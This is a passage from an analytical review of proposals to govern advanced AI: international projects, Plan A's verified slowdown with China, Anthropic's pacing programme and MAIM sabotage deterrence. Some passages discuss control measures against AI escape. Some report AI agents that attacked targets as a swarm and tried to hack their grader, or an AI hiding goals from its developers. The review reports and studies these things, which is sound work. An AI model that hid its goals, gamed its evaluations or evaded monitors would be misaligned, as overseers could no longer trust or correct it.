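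The opposing argument is that pooling Western chips would produce a larger lead, which the project could use to work on safety. The 2024 paper argues that the lead probably would not grow much once China reacted. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. MacAskill's later design spreads control among more countries and offers benefits to outsiders, but China could still see it as an American bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an allied project might start that race. MAGIC would better avoid this risk, provided that China joins.

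### Holding outsiders back

Hausenloy and colleagues rely on control of chips, and would lower the training threshold as algorithms improve. The consortium they propose could make this control harder, because its researchers might find ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. Anyone who applied those methods to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want reviewers to vet the research before the consortium shares it, even with member countries.

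MacAskill relies more on incentives. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably trained nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill does not explain in the draft how anyone would verify compliance, and a government that expected AGI to bring it global dominance might accept the loss of trade.

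The promise about sovereignty is hard to make credible. Forethought recognises that countries facing a possible world government might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack data centres, and recommends offering them major benefits and credible reassurances to prevent this. Kill switches and divided weights would give the founders some protection against the United States, but countries outside the project would have neither, only money and a promise from an organisation that might become too powerful to punish. Giving them useful AI early, as MacAskill suggests, would at least reduce their reasons to build their own. Whether states would accept such terms depends on what they want from AI and whom they fear.

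### Protecting the project's weights

Anyone who stole the weights could sidestep the training ban in either plan. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights unless governments help. A central project would have that help from the start.

MAGIC's facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can stay secret. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, yet the public learned its purpose only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. But the project is a poor precedent for keeping secrets from a rival state,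 because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed information about the bomb's design to Moscow.

In 2024, Forethought found it unclear whether one project would be safer from theft than several. One project has fewer security systems that could fail, but it is a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thought the US government could secure several projects well enough, although a thief could then choose the one with the weakest security.

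MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, possibly with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which lets a large enough group reconstruct a secret while a smaller group learns nothing. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, any six could unlock the model. This protects the weights in storage, but the founders have to unlock them to use the model, and the data centres running it then become targets. MAGIC would be easier to protect at first because it would release scientific results and keep its models inside the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single closed site could slow safety research, and offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though each extra laboratory would be another possible target for theft.

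## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing would let many companies keep developing advanced AI but limit how fast they may improve their systems, whereas MAGIC and MacAskill's coalition would put one organisation in charge of the most dangerous work. Supporters of pacing disagree widely about how much to slow down. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, wants the United States and China to hold back superintelligence for a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause but hopes to gain perhaps a year or two through company commitments and new laws. Both want to slow down largely because AI systems are starting to help build their successors.

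### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and it calls its recommended response Plan A. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a US president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept because it has similar fears about the technology and, since it is losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie.

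In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), as in the MIRI agreement, neither government has to trust the other. In the first year, both stop all new training runs while they locate the world's AI chips. People can keep using existing models. Large owners and suppliers declare their chip purchases and sales, and each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most other countries then join a group called the Consortium.

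Training resumes in 2030 in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check that it does. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling. Researchers then use vast numbers of these expert-level systems to work out how to align smarter ones. The scenario allows about five years for this, but the pause can continue if they fail.

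Companies would also have to publish almost all their AI research, though customers' conversations would stay private. In a July interview for 80,000 Hours by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, said publication would let safety researchers build on each other's work, outsiders spot unsafe practices, and the public see what values companies were putting into their models. It would also let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears that a few executives, or one president, could otherwise control all the most capable AI.

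The Consortium tries to get most improvements from larger training runs because governments can switch off a data centre, whereas a published algorithm can be copied by anyone and cannot be recalled. It can also forbid companies to use algorithms it considers too dangerous. The MIRI agreement would suppress such research, while Plan A would publish it and rely on controlling chips.

The scenario is slow only compared with a race. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. Critics have attacked these forecasts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points out that slower growth would not change the recommendations much.

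A more important assumption is that people can safely use AI systems as capable as top experts before anyone knows how to align them. Alexander says the case for safety rests mainly on control, meaning security that works even if an AI tries to escape. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

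A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey doubted that they would hold millions of expert-level systems either, and expected superintelligence to follow within a few years. A member of the Plan A team replied that legal research would be public and closely regulated. The team estimated around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040. This is a reasonable answer to the danger from people who break the rules, but less so to the commenter's concern, which was about the permitted systems.

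### Why its authors do not recommend a full halt

*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives. Plan S is an indefinite halt, for which the MIRI agreement is one model. The others involve sabotaging China's programme (B), slowing only the leading American company or companies (C) and racing (D). Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compares them in a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*, which also separates a version of Plan C with domestic regulation (C+). Hamamoto reports these estimates from it:

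| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows briefly | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

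The first two columns of figures are Lifland's own medians and assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of views among five authors. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His figures still give a 28% chance of takeover under the plan he prefers. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

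The table has no row for Plan S, so the choice between a slowdown and a halt rests on argument. The authors think a halt might be better than their own plan. It would also be simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. Their main objection is that a halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have made less progress on alignment than under a slowdown, because they would have had only weak AI systems to study and to help them.

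In that argument, the length of a slowdown matters less than the amount of safety work done during it, a ranking that *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* states directly. Lifland estimates that Plan A would give safety research 200,000 times as much compute as a race would. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person.

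Alexander gives further reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements often fail. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. He estimates that governments could not trace about 1.5% of chips, and says a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Like Scher and colleagues, he expects training to eventually become cheap enough to hide from inspectors. He adds that delay prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might reduce.

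Plan A's authors say the choice between Plans A and S depends on how durable a deal would be and how hard alignment is. A critic whom Mowshowitz cites argues that Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough that the world needs the plan, yet easy enough to solve before the deal breaks down. The plan needs the deal to last until about 2040, and its authors put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before then at about 50%.

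### What happens if the deal collapses

If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had made it, because Plan A lets companies keep building data centres. Plan A therefore proposes mutually assured compute destruction, a version of MAIM in which both sides agree to make themselves vulnerable. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country started a secret project, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo wants both countries to end up roughly where they were before the deal if it collapses.

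Tom Davidson doubts this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheating company could also use every published algorithm that the Consortium forbade.

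At that speed, inspectors who took several days to detect a violation might be too late. By then, the cheating country might have copied its model weights elsewhere, disabled the shutdown mechanisms or sent troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military away from the data centres it owns abroad.

He is more worried that governments would not carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the rival could soon rebuild. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides carried out their threats and were left with the chips in protected storage. The deal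 is meant to restore the old balance of power if it collapses, and that makes China's threat less believable.

The team knows about this problem, which Davidson raised when he commented on a draft. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than covert projects. The team's September summary for policymakers recommends self-destruct switches on data centres. These would make destruction faster, but a government would still have to decide to use them. Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval, which shows how hard he thinks that decision would be.

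Davidson also proposes an alternative in which developers stop building chips and data centres but let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then failed, there would be less hardware for a race. But smaller, more efficient models may rely on internal signals that people cannot interpret, whereas larger ones can reason in readable text. Better algorithms could also leak to secret projects. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards letting algorithms improve first, because governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them.

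If he is right about the threat, the authors' case against a halt is much weaker. They reject Plan S because it would probably collapse, but they give their own deal, Plan A, only an even chance of lasting until 2040. Plan A is still better if researchers have solved most of the alignment problem by the time it fails. If they haven't, the world would face the same race with far more compute.

### Who gains from catching up

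Plan A would deliberately spread dangerous capability. Davidson notes that as more companies and countries reached the frontier, more of them would be able to start a very fast intelligence explosion. Deterrence would also become harder. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the latter.

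The authors accept this risk because they think a monopoly would be worse. They expect that a company's leaders could use even an aligned AI to take power. The plan relies on public research and monitored data centres to prevent misuse by the larger group. The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objected that a plan like this could expand state power in the name of transparency. According to Hamamoto, the authors replied that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that publication would let the public see how it used them.

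Davidson also worries that China would gain the most. It would nearly match American compute and have access to the same algorithms, which would strengthen its position if a race resumed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are therefore the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors' ability to confirm that both sides are keeping to the terms would not make those terms acceptable.

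Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms will be hard to find, but replies that political limits can change suddenly in a crisis, as they did when governments imposed Covid lockdowns. That makes a deal possible, though not likely. In the July interview, the authors estimated a 5–20% chance of something like Plan A, slightly higher than the range in the supplement.

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz considers this in some ways the best objection and says that people who agree with it should oppose Plan A. The plan's drawbacks are worth accepting only if the default is a race that ends within a few years.

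### The staff statement and domestic pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Like Plan A, the letter makes international action its central request, but it came from inside the industry, and Amodei took up its phrase two months later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues judged that there is evidence for the letter's claim of rapid progress towards fully automated AI R&D, but found other parts of its case less clear.

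The AI Futures Project responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation, but the team now thinks it may be better to regulate American companies first and then expand the rules abroad. This would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and the American algorithms they could steal would be less advanced.

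The team suggested four possible rules:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety work, perhaps 70% and 25%
- a limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

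In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI R&D, and recommended cutting this to around 10%.

### Amodei's programme

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained in September why he had come to support slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because it is helping to build the next generation.

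The July attacks by OpenAI's agents also alarmed Amodei. The agents had worked as a swarm against targets that included the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used that time for alignment.

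The programme has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

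*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible US legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company also could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend this waiting period substantially. The waiting period targets AI R&D automation without stopping training, since people and older models could continue the research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks.

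Amodei wants the United States to discuss AI safety with China while keeping its export controls on chips. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. The White House later announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. His approach would require much less of China than Plan A, but China would also gain less, because it would remain behind the United States in AI.

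### The exchange over a pause

In his November 30 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

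Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcoming the essay but arguing that it did not go far enough. He supports the proposed risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks the waiting period is a good first step, though his modelling suggests it would gain only a few months. His central objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland concedes that Amodei never explicitly says domestic measures would be enough, but infers this view from how little Amodei writes about international coordination in the essay.

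The largest disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how training goes wrong. Kokotajlo's interview suggests this might not be enough, because an AI that knew its goals differed from its developers' intentions could hide the difference until it no longer needed to. Developers might then not see the most important failures in time to correct them. He also expects AI methods to change several times before superintelligence, and each change could force researchers to repeat their work. These are good reasons to distrust quick fixes, but they do not establish whether the work would take three years or thirty.

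The answer determines whether the United States could slow down alone. Anthropic has argued that stricter export controls, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's extra year or two would just fit within that if the United States achieved the lead and was willing to use almost all of it. A longer slowdown would let China catch up unless China slowed too. If Scher and colleagues are right that the lead is only about six months, it would be too short even for Amodei's programme.

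The two sides are closer on whether an agreement is likely. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and the AI Futures Project gives its own plan low odds. But Lifland thinks the United States should try anyway, and should pause AI R&D as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. He therefore shares some of Amodei's concern about a Chinese victory, but he treats it as a reason to end a pause if diplomacy fails, while Amodei treats it as a reason not to pause at all.

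They also disagree about what governments should measure. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on companies' compute for AI R&D, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes over whether a model is safe. He still wants the government to be able to block models, since he trusts companies even less to judge the risks of their own work. Plan A, too, would eventually require developers to make a case for safety before scaling up, but only after a pause and with their research open to everyone.

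## Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence by sabotage, could begin without one. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025.

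Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists (nonproliferation) and to build up their own chip factories, drone production and economies (competitiveness). Plan A keeps a version of MAIM as a fallback, whereas in their strategy the threat of sabotage comes first and agreements grow out of it.

### How the threat works

The argument for MAIM has four steps:

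1. A rival that builds a superintelligence and controls it threatens your survival, because it could invent weapons that overwhelm your defences or even disable your nuclear forces.
2. A rival that builds a superintelligence and loses control of it also threatens your survival, because the AI could destroy everyone.
3. You therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and you say so in advance.
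4. Your rival can make the same threat against you, so neither side makes the attempt.

Because of the second step, the argument works whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. A government only has to believe that superintelligence would be extremely powerful.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI R&D. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state that attempted this at full speed would probably lose control.

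MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, except that a state that "maims" an AI project acts before its rival has the weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The original paper describes MAIM as a deterrent that already exists by default, because states can spy on and damage each other's AI projects. It also recommends that governments keep those projects vulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney criticised the paper for blurring the description with the recommendation. The distinction matters because states might well attack each other's data centres without making anyone safer.

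### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly severe responses. A state would begin with espionage. If it found a dangerous project, it could move to covert sabotage, which slows training and may leave the developer unsure what went wrong. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary and deny that they are calling for attacks.

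A ladder is useful only if both sides understand it. Otherwise, a government might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper therefore recommends several ways to make the standoff more stable:

- Governments would explain in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond.
- Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
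- States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles.
- Inspectors would help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect trade secrets.
- States would improve their cyberweapons, so that they could stop a project without using missiles.

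The standoff would not last for decades. While it held, states would have a reason to accept inspections, because a country that could prove its project was safe would be less likely to be attacked. The paper ends with a slow, internationally supervised recursion whose benefits countries share. Plan A reaches a similar end through a negotiated deal.

### Why terrorists need a separate policy

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose and behave fairly predictably. Terrorists may not fit that description, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes limiting what they can do instead of trying to influence what they want. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI could help a similar group make something much worse, such as an engineered virus.

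The paper proposes three kinds of protection. Governments would track advanced chips through export licences, inspections and firmware that reports a chip's location. Developers would guard their model weights, and countries would agree not to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, because released weights cannot be recalled. Developers would also filter models' inputs and outputs, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive abilities.

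"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes securing weights against well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak them for ideological reasons. It does not propose keeping out a superpower's best spies, which it argues would take years, drive away foreign researchers and make rivals more nervous. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, added that stealing weights arguably counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between two countries. On that view, some theft between superpowers could help stabilise MAIM. However, the stolen weights could later leak to terrorists, so the plan depends on the thief guarding them well.

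This part of the strategy assumes that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, whose owners often leave software unpatched for years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that nonproliferation only gains time, and they say governments should use that time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure.

### The strategies it rejects

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a middle course and rejects three alternatives. One, a hands-off policy, would require no testing, allow chip sales to anyone and let companies release the weights of any model. Its supporters assume that AI favours defenders, an assumption the paper denies.

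Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop AI development once models showed hazardous abilities such as hacking. The authors object that armies want exactly those abilities, and that each side would continue in secret unless somebody could verify and enforce the treaty. This objection is fair against a voluntary pause but weak against the MIRI agreement, which includes inspections and, as a last resort, military strikes.

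The paper gives most attention to the monopoly strategy, in which the United States would run a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence before anyone else. China could see the site by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it. The paper only briefly mentions an international consortium like MAGIC, which it says has attracted less interest from policymakers. That doesn't address the idea's merits, and a consortium that included China would avoid much of the objection to an American project.

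### What MAIM takes for granted

The case for MAIM depends on five assumptions:

- *Frontier projects are large and visible.* Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.
- *Sabotage works and is cheaper than defence.* An attacker can choose between hackers, insiders, power supplies and missiles, while the developer has to protect all of them.
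- *States can recognise a dangerous project in time.* They have to learn what a rival is doing, understand what it means and respond before the project succeeds.
- *Leaders are deterrable.* They must believe the threat and prefer a shared, slower path to a gamble on dominance.
- *Few states matter.* Chip controls must keep large clusters away from governments and groups that would ignore the threat.

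In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz adds a sixth condition, that every major power must know the others take superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to prevent it.

The assumption that few states matter also needs care, because more countries can attack data centres than can build frontier AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete. Threatening to sabotage frontier projects would not deter a country that has none, so deterring it would require another kind of threat.

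### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how easily this kind of deterrence could fail. Suppose a government is considering a bid for superintelligence. It values success at 100, being sabotaged at −50, and holding back at 0. Its rival has an 80% chance of detecting the project in time, and every attack works. The expected value of the bid is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so the government holds back.

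| Situation | Chance of detection | Cost of being sabotaged | Expected payoff | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50 | −20 | Yes |
| Project is easier to hide | 60% | 50 | +10 | No |
| Sabotage does less harm | 80% | 20 | +4 | No |

The threat deters only if the chance of being stopped is higher than *G* / (*G* + *C*), where *G* is the prize for success and *C* is the loss from sabotage. That threshold is about 67% with the starting values and 83% if the loss is only 20. If success were worth 1,000, the rival would need a better than 95% chance of stopping the project. After detecting the project, the rival must also attack it successfully. If only three in four attacks work and a failed attack does no harm, an 80% chance of detection gives a 60% chance of stopping the project, and the threat fails as it does when the project is easier to hide.

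Fear of a rival can lead a government to race, just as a larger prize can. If the government expects its rival to race anyway, holding back may be worth −30, which makes a bid with an expected payoff of −20 the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses whether governments are in this position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Two earlier papers it cites, one by Katzke and Futerman, argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. If they are right, governments need reliable inspections more than better weapons.

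Similar arithmetic explains why nuclear deterrence is more robust. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the initial loss from acting. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, *π* is close to zero and no realistic prize would justify an attack. The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI would have no such ability to retaliate, because the winner would dominate it completely. Any penalty must therefore come before the race ends, so MAIM depends heavily on detecting a project early.

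### Whether states could see the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could track their rivals' AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model trained at far lower cost than its American competitors' models. Progress might also be hard to track because it could come in sudden jumps or be spread across a dozen or more companies with many sites.

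Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might overlook a new model design and do nothing. Each government would also know that the other might attack on a mistaken suspicion, which gives both a reason to strike first. Espionage adds to the problem because the information that lets a state monitor its rival can also help it catch up.

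Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that governments would spy, misjudge and panic without MAIM too, and that the plan's inspections and agreed warnings would help. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare to attack based on that uncertain information, and better preparation makes a mistaken attack easier to carry out.

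The original MAIM paper suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that a government would need those inspections to make the threat credible, because without them it could not tell whether its rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. He thinks the government could solve this problem only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence gives states a motive to accept inspections. That explains why both sides might want inspections, but not how a government could make a credible threat before it had them.

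A government might have accurate information about a rival's AI project and still not consider it a threat. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely prepare for unlikely dangers. But a government usually needs more conviction to order an attack than to plan one.

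### Where to draw the line

The clearest red line in the MAIM proposal is an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects, as do Wildeford and Delaney, that a country could approach it through small steps, none of which seems worth a war, which strategists call salami slicing. AI systems can do a growing share of AI research without any obvious moment when the research becomes fully automated. Much of that growth would come from better general programming models, so rivals watching for projects aimed at recursion would miss it.

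Waiting for a recursion to begin before sabotaging a project may also leave too little time. Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They add that if this trigger proved too late, inspections would let states agree on an earlier one.

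Their more interesting reply is that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows precisely how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would.

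These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve events that everyone would recognise. A blackout or an aircraft over Estonia becomes public within minutes, whereas a company may not even know that it has raised the automated share of its research from 60% to 80%. A vague line and poor information leave a government guessing both what its rival will tolerate and what its rival believes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a small attack could resolve this uncertainty by showing that somebody has crossed the line, though it would do so only if the target understood the message.

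MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could see these more easily, and sabotage would have more time to work. But this would make MAIM close to a halt, because it would stop advanced AI development long before anyone approached superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier developers as easy targets. They say most companies have lax security, depend on huge data centres, and buy hardware through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Their critics mostly accept that attacks would do damage but doubt that the damage would be enough.

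Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the best-known case of covert sabotage, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and he asks what a few months of delay would achieve.

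Missiles would destroy more, but there are many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the MAIM paper's claim that nobody can defend a data centre against hypersonic missiles. An attacker could probably destroy any one data centre but might not be able to destroy enough of them to end the programme.

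Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had made a more basic criticism in 2025. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well carry on. In the worked example, this would mean that sabotage left the country no worse off than holding back. *C* would then be zero, and the threat would deter only if the rival was certain to stop the project.

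Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they doubt any government would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected a strong response. They say MAIM would be useful even against one that did, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it carried on, it would reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify "sober next steps".

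Under the second answer, MAIM would slow a determined rival instead of stopping it, though a plan that raises costs and exposes intentions may still be worth having. "Sober next steps" presumably means harsher attacks, perhaps on targets beyond AI. These would raise *C* and make the threat more effective, but they would also change MAIM's purpose from making a project fail to punishing a country for trying, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous.

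### Whether the threats would start a war

A state that attacks its rival's data centres has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and the United States might count on this. The threat of retaliation could therefore prevent the sabotage that was meant to discourage a country from seeking dominance in AI.

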